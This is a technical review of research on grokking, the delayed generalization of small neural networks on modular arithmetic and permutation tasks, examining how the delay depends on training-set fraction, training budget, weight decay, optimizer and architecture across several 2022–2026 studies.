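In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured these two times separately. They trained small transformers of many widths on half of the modular division table, and trained the same networks on random answers to find out how long pure memorization takes. Memorization took longer when the data filled more of a network's storage capacity. Their fitted formula gives about 15 epochs when the data fill 2% of the capacity and about 3,100 when they fill half. Small networks often generalized without a delay because memorizing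 would have taken them longer than generalizing.

A larger table has a similar effect. At moduli 197 and 199, half the table contains more than 19,000 equations, and no network size showed a delay between 99% training accuracy and 98% validation accuracy in all ten runs. A training fraction of 50% can therefore produce a long delay on one table and none on another.

General statements about "large" fractions are therefore unreliable. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) used only 20% of the addition table modulo 97, on the grounds that networks trained on more would generalize without the delay. That may be true of its networks, but OpenAI's division run used 50% of a table of almost the same size and had the longest delay in the original paper.

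### How a budget creates an apparent minimum

Suppose a network needs 20,000 steps at a training fraction of 30%, and each percentage point removed increases the number of steps by a further 45%. It would need about 88,000 steps at 26% and 128,000 at 25%. With a budget of 100,000 steps, a researcher who tested whole percentages would conclude that the network needs at least 26% of the table. With 500,000 steps, the apparent minimum would be 22%, although nothing about the network changes at either fraction.

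The data efficiency curves in the original paper don't show whether there is a real minimum training fraction or only one set by the training-step budget. If the delay kept growing at the S5 rate at lower fractions, each tenfold increase in the budget would lower the apparent minimum by about six or seven percentage points. If there were a real minimum, no increase in the budget would help below it.

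In a related experiment, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, held a network's weights at 1.3 times the total size at which it normally generalized. At their lowest learning rate, most runs generalized between steps 20,000 and 30,000. In an earlier report, they had stopped at step 20,000, before any run generalized, and wrongly concluded that large weights prevent grokking. When they let the weights change freely, the weights' total size at generalization varied by only 1–2% between training fractions of 30% and 65%.

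### The least data that determines the answer

There may still be a real minimum training-set size. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) proposed that this critical size is the smallest amount of data that determines how a network must arrange its symbols.

They worked this out for ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9, which gives 55 sums if a + b and b + a count as one. Their network assigns each number an embedding, adds the two embeddings and passes the result to a small decoder network, which produces the answer. This addition is built in, so training only has to find the embeddings and train the decoder to turn their sums into answers.

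Suppose the training set contains 6 + 8 and 5 + 9, which both equal 14. If the decoder fits both and never gives the same output for two different inputs, the embeddings must satisfy

E₆ + E₈ = E₅ + E₉

so the four points form a parallelogram. Every such match adds a constraint. With enough of them, the numbers have to lie at equal distances along a straight line, and only its position, direction and spacing remain free. The network can then answer 7 + 7 without having seen it, because E₇ + E₇ lands on the same point as E₆ + E₈.

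In a smaller case, with only the numbers 0 to 5, seven of the 21 sums are enough to determine the whole line. Training on 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 puts 1 halfway between 0 and 2. Also training on 0 + 4, 1 + 3, 2 + 4, 3 + 3 and 1 + 5 fixes the places of 3, 4 and 5.

For the numbers 0 to 9, Liu and colleagues calculated that the probability that a random training set determines the line rises sharply at a training fraction of about 40%, or 22 sums. They then trained networks and counted the steps until more than 95% of the possible parallelograms had formed. That number also changed sharply at about 40%. The runs lasted only 10,000 steps, so the experiment alone cannot show whether a network that had not passed 95% by then would ever do so.

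Their theory does predict an infinite time. It replaces the real loss with a simpler one that measures how far the embeddings are from satisfying the constraints. The slowest part of the error then shrinks in proportion to e^(−λ₃t), and the number of steps needed is proportional to

1 / (λ₃η)

where η is the learning rate of the embeddings and λ₃ is the third-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the constraints. (The two smallest are always zero, because shifting or stretching the line breaks no constraint.) If the training set leaves the line undetermined, λ₃ is zero too, and the network never reaches it except by luck. Above the threshold, λ₃ increases on average with more data, so the time falls. Real training times followed this prediction only roughly, perhaps because the theory leaves out how the decoder learns.

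Even a fully determined line does not guarantee perfect validation accuracy on this task. The answers to 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 8 + 9 and 9 + 9 each occur only once among the 55 sums, so the network cannot learn those answers if the sums are held out.

The 40% threshold also depends on the table being tiny. The first equation with a given answer adds no constraint, and each later one adds at most one. Placing n symbols takes roughly n constraints. By this rough count, about 200 well-chosen equations, or 2% of the table, might determine addition modulo 97. In practice, networks need far more. The transformers trained by Nanda and colleagues failed to generalize from 10% of the addition table modulo 401, although those roughly 16,000 equations were more than enough to determine the rule.

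A different kind of minimum may apply there. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) notes that the circuit theory of Varma and his colleagues also implies a critical amount of data. Below that amount, memorizing takes smaller weights than computing the rule, so weight decay favours memorizing.

The best evidence for this is "ungrokking", in which a network that has already generalized stops generalizing after further training on a small enough subset of the data. Too little training cannot explain that failure, because the network had already learned the rule.

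### Four phases of learning

Liu and colleagues also mapped how training settings affect the outcome. They sorted runs into four phases according to when accuracy passed 90%:

| Phase | Training accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Validation accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Delay between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
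| Memorization | Yes | No | – |
| Confusion | No | No | – |

The resulting phase diagrams vary learning rates and weight decay but not the training fraction, which was 45 of the 55 sums in the addition experiments. One diagram compares the embeddings' learning rate with the decoder's. If the decoder learns fast and the embeddings slowly, the decoder memorizes the training sums before the numbers' embeddings have lined up. If the embeddings learn somewhat faster than the decoder, the network generalizes with little delay. A very slow decoder delays both memorization and generalization.

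In the diagrams that vary weight decay, grokking lies between comprehension and memorization. Liu and colleagues concluded that grokking is an undesirable result of badly tuned settings. As evidence, they trained a transformer on addition modulo 53. With enough dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, the transformer generalized in under 1,000 steps and the delay disappeared.

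The phases also depend on the number of training steps allowed. OpenAI's division run would count as memorization here, because its validation accuracy was still near chance at step 100,000. Some networks in the memorization region may therefore have grokked with more training.

### A much shallower curve in 2026

The broadest recent sweep found a far weaker dependence than the S5 curve. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks without attention on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. The 384 combinations of settings included training fractions of 30%, 50%, 70% and 97%, and each run could last 150,000 steps. Among the 297 runs that reached 95% validation accuracy, the time to do so roughly followed

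T ∝ D^(−2.04)

where D is the training fraction and the other settings stay fixed. Doubling the training data makes generalization about four times as fast. The exponent was similar for addition (−1.95) and division (−2.12), and changed only from −2.15 to −1.88 as Kataria raised the accuracy threshold from 85% to 99%.

If this formula held below 30%, cutting the training fraction from 30% to 25% would lengthen training by 45%. On S5, cutting it by one percentage point had about the same effect. To match the S5 figures between 30% and 25%, the exponent would have to be between −9 and −11.

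The two results could both be right. Kataria tested no fraction below 30%, and most of those tested were probably far above the minimum, where even a steep curve flattens. The task and the type of network also differed. The fit leaves out 59 runs that did not generalize within the budget, and if many of these had low training fractions, it understates the effect of having less data. A separate analysis that included them gave effects in the same direction, but this does not confirm the exponent.

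Each combination ran only once. When Kataria repeated ten of them with five seeds each, the time typically varied by about 8%, but for one fast combination it varied by 68%, and one of that combination's five runs failed.

### When more data slows learning

More data does not speed up generalization on every task. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) studies transformers trained on three-digit multiplication and on a sequence-alignment task. In the alignment task, the network receives two five-letter strings and fills in a 6 × 6 table of scores for how well they match. With more training examples, the transformers learned multiplication faster, until the improvement levelled off. They learned alignment fastest with an intermediate number of examples, and larger training sets required more updates.

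To see why, So and colleagues attached to each answer four random bits that the network could only memorize. Memorizing these bits took longer as the training set grew, so the network may also take longer to fit whatever the rule does not yet explain. Experiments with simpler rules pointed to another cause. A small random sample can contain accidental patterns that help a network find the rule, and these patterns fade as the sample grows. When the researchers deliberately added such patterns for one rule, the network generalized sooner, even on data without them.

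They define the critical dataset size as the smallest size at which any run reaches a chosen accuracy within 50,000 updates, so the definition explicitly depends on the training budget.

### A small network with many seeds

In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, a July 2026 preprint, Ootani studied a transformer with about 12,000 weights and counted how many random seeds generalized. On addition modulo 10, the ten seeds shown in the main plot generalized between about epoch 320 and epoch 760. These runs trained on 80% of the 100 equations, and training accuracy was never far ahead of validation accuracy, so they barely count as grokking by the definition used for the OpenAI experiments.

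The study counts a run as successful at 70% validation accuracy, which is low for addition. With 80% of the table in the training set, a network that memorized it and learned only to ignore the order of the numbers would score about 73% on the rest. Ootani also tried a threshold of 80%, which lowered the share of successful runs from nine in ten to seven in ten at the best weight decay.

The tests of training fraction used harder tasks with four input digits and 10,000 possible inputs. The table gives the number of successful runs.

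| Task | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ab + cd) mod 7 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| (ab + cd) mod 9 | – | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| (ab + cd) mod 10 | – | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| (a + b)(c + d) mod 10 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Runs with ten seeds per task narrowed the range for the required training fraction on the two tasks modulo 10. At a fraction of 20%, four runs succeeded on the first task and three on the second. At 30%, all ten succeeded on the first and nine on the second. Ootani concluded that the required fraction depends mainly on the number of possible answers and less on the form of the calculation. This pattern did not hold near the threshold on a task with three inputs, (ab + c) modulo M. With 30% of the data, no run succeeded modulo 5 and all ten did modulo 6.

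The limit on training length probably makes these thresholds look sharper than they are. Ootani capped runs at 1,200 to 1,500 epochs, with batches of 16. An epoch has 250 steps at a training fraction of 40% but only 63 at 10%, so the networks trained on 10% of the data also received about a quarter as many updates as those trained on 40%. Giving every run the same number of steps would separate the effect of less data from the effect of fewer updates.

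Chance also affects the outcome. Ootani trained the same 300 seeds twice on addition modulo 10, changing only the number of processor threads, which alters the order in which the computer adds numbers and so the rounding errors. The outcome changed for 49 seeds, but the totals were similar, with 74 successes on one thread and 81 on four. Switching from a CPU to a GPU changed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds but left the total almost the same. A single run close to the threshold is therefore poor evidence about whether a training fraction is sufficient, and even three runs can mislead.

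### Exponential growth or a divergence

The published data establish neither an exponential law nor a divergence at a critical fraction. An exponential fits the S5 measurements at training fractions between 25% and 30%, but other curves fit this short range about as well. The table shows the factor by which each of three curves, chosen here for illustration, multiplies the training time.

| Curve, with D in percent | From 30% to 25% | From 25% to 20% |
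|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 45% more per point removed | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Power law, D⁻¹⁰ | 6.2 | 9.3 |
| Divergence at 14%, (D − 14)⁻⁵ | 6.5 | 20.7 |

All three agree with the reported rise between 30% and 25%, but only the last has a fraction at which the time becomes infinite. Distinguishing them would require many seeds at closely spaced fractions below 25%, with training limits high enough for most runs to finish. None of the 2026 sweeps did this on S5 or on modular arithmetic.

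Theory gives some reason to expect a divergence. Besides the model of Liu and colleagues, *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (2022) derives an exact delay for a simple classifier, and the average delay shrinks as the training set grows. As a training set approaches the edge of allowing generalization, the delay grows to infinity, but only logarithmically, so it would stay modest until very close to the edge. The review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) also reports that solvable models can have long delays near critical points. These models are much simpler than a transformer learning S5.

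Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, tested for a sharp transition in trained networks. They used a method from physics, where a phase transition becomes sharper in larger systems and the curves measured for different system sizes cross near one point. They treated the modulus as the system size and found such crossings in a measure of the networks' internal representations. Their statistical comparison strongly favoured a transition over a gradual change. This result supports a real boundary on modular addition but does not show how fast training time grows near that boundary.

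For S5, "exponential" fairly describes how training time rises as the training fraction falls from 30% to 25%. Kataria's power law fits better for modular arithmetic well above the minimum fraction. A real minimum probably exists where weight decay favors memorizing over learning the rule, though the minimum reported for most tasks depends partly on the training budget. None of these curves would fit So and colleagues' alignment task, because training time there rises again with more data.

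## How weight decay changes the delay, from the first comparison to 2026

Besides the training fraction, researchers most often connect the delay with weight decay, which slightly shrinks every weight at each step. Power and colleagues compared it with six other changes to training on S5 and found that it helped most. Several 2026 studies measured how the time to generalize depends on the strength of weight decay.

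### The first comparison

The baseline was Adam without weight decay, with a learning rate of 0.001 and random batches. The other runs changed it as follows.

| Variant | Change from the baseline |
|---|---|
| Full batch | Computes each gradient on the whole training set |
| Full batch with update noise | Also adds a random number, with standard deviation 1, to each weight's update before multiplying by the learning rate |
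| Weight noise | Adds random numbers with standard deviation 0.01 to the weights |
| Dropout | Randomly sets a tenth of the values that each layer adds to zero |
| Lower learning rate | 0.0003 |
| Higher learning rate | 0.003 |
| Weight decay toward zero | AdamW with a decay of 1 |
| Weight decay toward the initial weights | AdamW with a decay of 1, pulling each weight back to its starting value |

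The team drew a data efficiency curve for each variant, again with three runs per training fraction and up to 100,000 steps per run. All the methods reached 100% training accuracy within 1,000 to 10,000 steps, so the main differences appeared after that. Networks trained with weight decay toward zero needed less than half as much training data as those trained with most other methods. Noise also helped, which is one reason the team suspected that flat minima played a role.

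Decay toward the initial weights replaces the usual shrinkage with

w ← w − ηλ(w − w₀)

where w₀ is the weight's starting value. This was also effective, though not quite as effective as decay toward zero. Power and colleagues concluded that part of the benefit comes from favouring weights near zero, which seem to suit small algorithmic tasks, but that this can't be the whole explanation.

The comparison probably favored weight decay somewhat. The team had tuned its default settings, including a weight decay of 1, partly by their performance on S5, the same task it used for the comparison. It tested dropout, weight noise and weight decay at only one strength each. Dropout or weight noise might therefore have done better with more tuning, and the experiment could not show how the effect of weight decay changes with its strength.

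The curves also measure how much data a network needs to generalize within a fixed number of steps, not how long the delay is. A network that generalizes at step 2,000 counts the same as one that generalizes at step 99,000. If a method needs less data, the curves can't show whether it speeds up generalization, which has the same effect as allowing more steps, or lowers the fraction of data below which a network never generalizes.

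### Was weight decay essential?

In the OpenAI paper on grokking, Power and colleagues called weight decay "particularly effective", but their best-known run, on division, had none. Some of their S5 networks also generalized with full-batch Adam and no decay or added noise, at high training fractions. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, cite the paper when they write that grokking was first reported on small datasets "where weight decay proved essential". This misreading is common and easy to make, because Power and colleagues used a decay of 1 in most of their other experiments and explain only in the appendix that the division run did not.

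In the experiments that Wang and colleagues ran themselves, weight decay did decide the outcome. They trained a two-layer network on 80% of an addition table, with random answers for a tenth of the training equations, and compared four strengths of decay:

| Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fits all the training equations, wrong answers included, but scores 0% on the held-out ones |
| 0.0001 | Reaches almost 100% on the training equations, wrong answers included, and on the held-out ones |
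| 0.0005 | Generalizes but stops fitting the wrong answers |
| 0.001 | Does not converge |

The third result agrees with Doshi and colleagues' finding that regularization can make a network unlearn wrong answers it has memorized. The first result shows only that this network did not generalize without weight decay in the time it was trained.

### The time scale of weight decay

A weight that receives no other update loses a share ηλ (the learning rate times the strength of the decay) at every step, so after n steps it has shrunk to

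wₙ = (1 − ηλ)ⁿ w₀ ≈ e^(−ηλn) w₀

With OpenAI's usual settings, a learning rate η of 0.001 and a weight decay λ of 1, a weight changed only by decay halves in about 693 steps. The natural unit of time is 1/(ηλ), here 1,000 steps. The weight shrinks to a tenth of its size in 2.3 units and to a hundredth in 4.6, whatever the settings. At the same learning rate, a run of 100,000 steps contains 100 units at λ = 1 but only one at λ = 0.01, so two runs of the same length can differ greatly in how much decay shrinks the weights.

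Most weights in a network also receive other updates, so it is not obvious that this unit should govern grokking. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) explains why it does in linear models, whose predictions are weighted sums of fixed features. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the correct answer is always x₁, and x₂ happens to be zero in every training example. Training quickly sets w₁ to 1, but w₂ receives no gradient because it has no effect on the training predictions. If w₂ starts at 5, the model is off by 5 on any new example with x₂ = 1, and without weight decay this error never shrinks. With decay, w₂ shrinks toward zero, and so does the error. At η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the error falls below 0.05 after about 4,600 steps, long after the model has fitted its training data.

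A linear model with more weights than training examples always has directions along which the weights can move without changing any training prediction. Kim showed that the slow part of the improvement on new data comes only from those of these directions that change predictions on new examples. Decay helps in the example because the correct value of w₂ is zero. If the correct value were 3, the error would fall from 2 to zero as w₂ shrank from 5 to 3, then grow to 3 as w₂ continued to zero.

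Momentum changes the unit. An optimizer with momentum β adds a share β of its previous movement to each new one, so a steady push builds up to 1 + β + β² + …, or 1/(1 − β), times its original size. If weight decay enters as a penalty in the loss, it builds up too, and the natural unit becomes

(1 − β)/(ηλ)

With β = 0.9, decay works ten times as fast if the penalty is part of the loss. If the optimizer applies the shrinkage separately, the time unit stays 1/(ηλ). In an artificial linear model with β = 0.95, Kim measured shrinkage of about 0.21% per step with the penalty and 0.01% with separate decay, close to the predicted factor of 20. This confirms the algebra but isn't evidence about neural networks.

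The early S5 comparison suggests that the linear explanation is incomplete. In a linear model trained by plain gradient descent, the weights keep their starting values along directions that don't affect predictions on the training data. Decay toward the initial weights would not change the weights along those directions, so it could not improve predictions on new data in this way. In the OpenAI transformer, however, decay toward the initial weights worked almost as well as decay toward zero, so decay must do more there than remove what is left of the random starting weights.

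### A fitted slope of 1.01

Kim also tested the formula on a small neural network, using addition modulo 17. The training set contained 158 of the 289 equations in the table. The network had two layers with a squaring operation between them, and 128 hidden units. Kim trained it on the squared error using full-batch gradient descent with momentum, and made the starting weights five times larger than usual so that the network would memorize first.

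In the main run, with η = 0.2, λ = 0.0003 and β = 0.9, the network fitted its training set by about step 400. Validation accuracy passed 50% at about step 7,000 and 90% at about step 10,500. The natural unit for these settings is 1,667 steps, so reaching 90% took about 6.3 units.

Kim then tried all 27 combinations of three learning rates (η = 0.2, 0.5 and 1), three decay strengths (λ = 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0003) and three momentum values (β = 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95). Among the runs that reached 90% validation accuracy, a log–log plot of the time against (1 − β)/(ηλ) had a fitted slope of 1.01. A slope of 1 means the time is proportional to this quantity.

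The fit is close, but it is weaker evidence about weight decay than it seems. A higher learning rate or more momentum speeds up almost any kind of gradient descent, so a factor of (1 − β)/η would be expected even without weight decay. Only the dependence on λ is specific to weight decay, and λ varied just threefold. If the time had not depended on λ and all 27 runs had finished, the slope on this grid would still have been about 0.79. All the runs also used the same training set and starting weights.

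Other measurements from the main run fit the linear theory less well. Late in training, the validation loss approached its final level at 0.045% per step, against a prediction of 0.060%. Kim also identified the directions that did not affect the training predictions at step 2,000. The weights shrank along these directions several times more slowly than the loss fell. Kim attributes this to the network learning new features, which changes the directions. The linear model may therefore give the right time scale for this network even though its mechanism is only part of the cause.

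### A wider range of decay strengths

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* tests the dependence on λ better, because it varies the decay over a much larger range with the other settings fixed. The researchers trained a four-layer network without attention (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) and a one-layer transformer on 20% of the addition table modulo 97. They used stochastic gradient descent for the MLP (momentum 0.9, learning rate 0.03) and AdamW for the transformer (learning rate 0.001). They ran each setting three times, for up to 400,000 steps per run, and measured the delay from 99% training accuracy to 99% validation accuracy.

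The last two columns below give the results in natural units, assuming the MLP's weight decay passed through the momentum, as it does in the standard version of that optimizer.

| Network | Weight decay | Runs that generalized | Mean delay in steps | Natural unit in steps | Delay in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – | 333,333 | – |
| MLP | 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 66,667 | 5.8 |
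| MLP | 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 33,333 | 6.6 |
| MLP | 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 | 6,667 | 6.8 |
| MLP | 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 | 3,333 | 7.6 |
| MLP | 0.002 or 0.005 | 0 of 3 each | Never fits the training set | – | – |
| Transformer | 0.01 | 0 of 3 | – | 100,000 | – |
| Transformer | 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 202,667 | 10,000 | 20 |
| Transformer | 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 35,333 | 2,000 | 18 |
| Transformer | 1 | 3 of 3 | 44,000 | 1,000 | 44 |
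| Transformer | 2 | 3 of 3 | 65,333 | 500 | 131 |
| Transformer | 5 | 3 of 3 | 24,000 | 200 | 120 |

For the MLP, the delay was close to inversely proportional to the weight decay over a twentyfold range, from 0.00005 to 0.001. This is the strongest support for the 1/λ part of the formula in any of these studies. The delay of six to eight units is close to the 6.3 in Kim's main run, but the tasks, networks and accuracy thresholds differ, so this may be a coincidence.

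The researchers describe a narrow "Goldilocks" range of weight decay. The lower limit depends on how long the network is trained. At a decay of 0.00001, a delay of six to eight units would last at least 1.9 million steps, nearly five times the length of these runs, so the MLP's failure there does not show that such weak decay never works. The upper limit seems more likely to be real. At 0.002, only twice the best value, the network did not reach 99% training accuracy within 60,000 steps.

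The transformer generalized at every decay from 0.1 to 5, the strongest tried. The delay fell almost sixfold between 0.1 and 0.5, as the 1/λ rule predicts, but showed no clear trend after that. The researchers nevertheless call 5 the best value. A second set of five runs at 5 had a mean delay of 50,800 steps, the same as five earlier runs at 1. Beyond about 0.5, something other than the rate of shrinkage evidently limited how soon this transformer could generalize. All three runs at 0.1 generalized, which also contradicts the paper's statement that a decay of 1 is "required to reliably induce grokking with AdamW".

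According to the study, the transformer needs 5,000 times as much weight decay as the MLP, but much of this difference comes from how the optimizers apply weight decay. At its best setting, 0.001, the MLP shrinks a weight that receives no other updates by about 0.03% per step once momentum has built up. The transformer shrinks such a weight by 0.05% per step at a decay of 0.5, where its delay was similar. Weight decay values (λ) from different optimizers can be compared only after accounting for the learning rate and, where it applies, the momentum.

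### Activation functions and architecture

The same study found that the effect of weight decay depends on the activation function, the nonlinear operation between layers. The researchers trained four-layer MLPs with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero; GELU, a smooth version of ReLU; and tanh, which squeezes values into the range from −1 to 1. They used two groups of settings, with five runs each.

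| Activation | Decay 0.002, learning rate 0.01, width 256 | Decay 0.0005, learning rate 0.03, width 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, mean delay 45,600 |
| ReLU | 2 of 5, mean delay 266,000 | 5 of 5, mean delay 196,800 |
| Tanh | 3 of 5, mean delay 242,667 | 2 of 5, mean delay 188,000 |

GELU was the worst choice in the first group and the best in the second. The researchers' explanation is that the weight decay in the first group was too strong for the GELU network to memorize its training set. This fits with the wider GELU network failing at a weight decay of 0.002, but the two groups also differ in learning rate and width, so the table alone does not isolate the effect of weight decay.

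They also found that GELU and ReLU networks generalized when their weights had shrunk to almost the same average size, and reported that GELU got there 6.9 times faster. That figure compares runs with different decay strengths, 0.001 for GELU and 0.0005 for ReLU. With the same learning rate and a decay strength of 0.0005 for both, the delay was 54,000 steps for GELU and 180,000 for ReLU, a factor of 3.3. This difference is still large, so predicting the delay requires information about the network as well as the natural unit.

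The comparison between architectures is less certain. With a decay of 0.0005 for the MLP and 1 for the transformer, the mean delays were 45,600 and 50,800 steps, a ratio of 1.11. After choosing the best decay for each, the researchers got 26,800 and 50,800 steps, a ratio of 1.90, and called this the definitive comparison. They attributed the smaller gap in the first comparison to a poor choice of decay for the transformer, but the transformer's mean delay did not change, and only the MLP's fell. The transformer's five delays in the second comparison had a standard deviation of 38,745 steps, which is too large to tell whether the architectures really differ.

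Chance can affect the delay more than any of these choices. In five runs of a two-layer MLP with the same settings, four had delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth never generalized. An average of three runs can therefore be very inaccurate.

### Four outcomes in 7,560 runs

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, mapped the combined effect of learning rate and weight decay in much finer detail. They trained 7,560 networks on addition modulo 23, one for each combination of 84 learning rates (η) from 0.1 to 100 and 90 decay strengths (λ) from 0.000005 to 0.002. Each network had a single hidden layer of 256 units and trained on 368 of the 529 equations for 24,000 steps. They used squared error and full-batch gradient descent without momentum, so the natural unit of time is 1/(ηλ) steps.

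They sorted the runs into four outcomes, using a threshold of 90% accuracy, and showed one example of each:

| Outcome | Accuracy | Learning rate in the example | Weight decay in the example | Natural unit in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | Training above 90% at the end, validation not | 0.87 | 0.000033 | 34,900 |
| Grokking | Both above 90% at the end | 2.36 | 0.000118 | 3,580 |
| Forgetting | Training passes 90% but ends below it | 1.43 | 0.00125 | 558 |
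| No fitting | Training never passes 90% | 28.7 | 0.00019 | 184 |

The memorizing network stopped after 0.7 natural units. The grokking network reached 90% validation accuracy at step 8,300, after 2.3 units. The forgetting network peaked at 94.8% training accuracy and ended at 20.4%. The last example failed for a different reason, a learning rate too high for stable training. This definition of grokking requires no delay, so it also includes networks that generalized as soon as they fitted the training set.

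Along most of the border between memorization and grokking, ηλ stayed near 0.00011, which corresponds to 2.6 natural units in 24,000 steps. Networks below the border had not had enough time, and a longer budget should move the border toward weaker decay. On a log–log plot, the border had a slope of −1.17, somewhat steeper than the −1 that a constant ηλ would give.

Within the grokking region, the time at which validation accuracy first reached 10% was also proportional to 1/(ηλ). But a network could reach 10% without learning to add, by memorizing the training set and ignoring the order of the numbers, because the training set contains the same sum in the opposite order for five-sevenths of the held-out equations. The team's second experiment, which trained 1,890 small transformers for 60,000 steps, is more convincing because it used a threshold of 80%, which such a network would not reach.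 The time was again proportional to 1/(ηλ), with a median of 0.92 units.

### Why too much decay fails

Pracher and colleagues have an explanation for both the time scale and the failures at strong decay. In a network trained on the squared error, weight decay keeps the outputs slightly short of their targets. For each pattern in the answers, the share of the target that remains unlearned is

2λ′/(Λ + 2λ′)

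Here Λ measures how easily the network can currently produce the pattern, and λ′ is the weight decay, rescaled to match how the loss averages over examples. At λ′ = 0.01, the network misses 2% of a pattern with Λ = 1 but 29% of one with Λ = 0.05. The remaining error is largest for patterns that the network represents poorly, and this error continues to train them after training accuracy reaches 100%. For modular addition, these patterns include the regular waves from which the network can build the general rule.

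Decay also shrinks whatever the network learns. Above a certain decay strength, the useful patterns stop growing before they are large enough to give correct answers on new equations. At a somewhat higher strength, the network cannot fit its training set. In the theory, both limits depend only on λ, while the border of memorization depends on ηλ and the number of steps, so longer training can make up for weak decay but not for excessive decay.

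The fitted limits were 0.0007 for generalizing and 0.00084 for fitting the training set. The researchers set both limits using the observed results, so neither is an independent prediction. The limit for generalizing is also the upper end of the range of decay strengths used to fit the curve, so it is hard to tell whether the data or the choice of range determined it.

In a separate experiment, the team changed the networks' early features directly. They trained 40 pairs of networks on addition modulo 97. The networks in each pair had the same starting weights, training set, learning rate and decay, but for the first 3,000 steps one received an extra penalty that pushed its features toward those of an already trained network. The mean time to 50% validation accuracy was 13,528 steps with the penalty and 20,200 without it. The natural unit was about 9,500 steps for both groups, so the networks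 with better early features needed fewer units. In Kim's linear model, by contrast, the features never change. Pracher and colleagues acknowledge that fixed-feature models also produce the 1/(ηλ) scaling, so the scaling alone is not enough to decide between the explanations.

All three 2026 studies are preprints on tiny tasks. Kim used a single set of starting weights in the sweeps, as did Pracher and colleagues. The theory in both papers is for squared error with full-batch training, whereas OpenAI used cross-entropy, AdamW and random batches. The transformer in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* comes closest to OpenAI's setup, but it followed the 1/(ηλ) rule over only part of the range.

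### Training without weight decay

As λ approaches zero, the natural unit grows without bound, and so does the delay in both theories. But OpenAI's division run and networks trained by Thilak and colleagues and by Gromov all generalized without decay. Kim says the theory does not explain grokking without explicit weight decay. None of the three sweeps tested a decay of exactly zero. Without decay, something else has to keep changing the network after it has memorized the training data, and what that is depends on the loss and the optimizer.

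Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so some gradient always remains. Plain gradient descent's steps shrink with the gradient, while Adam's stay large. This difference probably explains much of why Thilak and colleagues' transformer, trained on division, generalized with Adam but not with stochastic gradient descent. Adam's large late steps may also cause the slingshots, after which validation accuracy often jumped.

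The squared error can reach zero, at which point the gradient disappears. Gromov's network still generalized with plain full-batch gradient descent. A likely reason is that accuracy reaches 100% well before the squared error reaches zero. If the target for the correct answer is 1 and the network outputs 0.4 for it and less than 0.3 for every other answer, the equation counts as correct, but a large error remains. That error can train the network's features in the same way as the error that weight decay maintains, although without decay it eventually runs out. Generalization would therefore depend on the network learning the rule before the error is gone.
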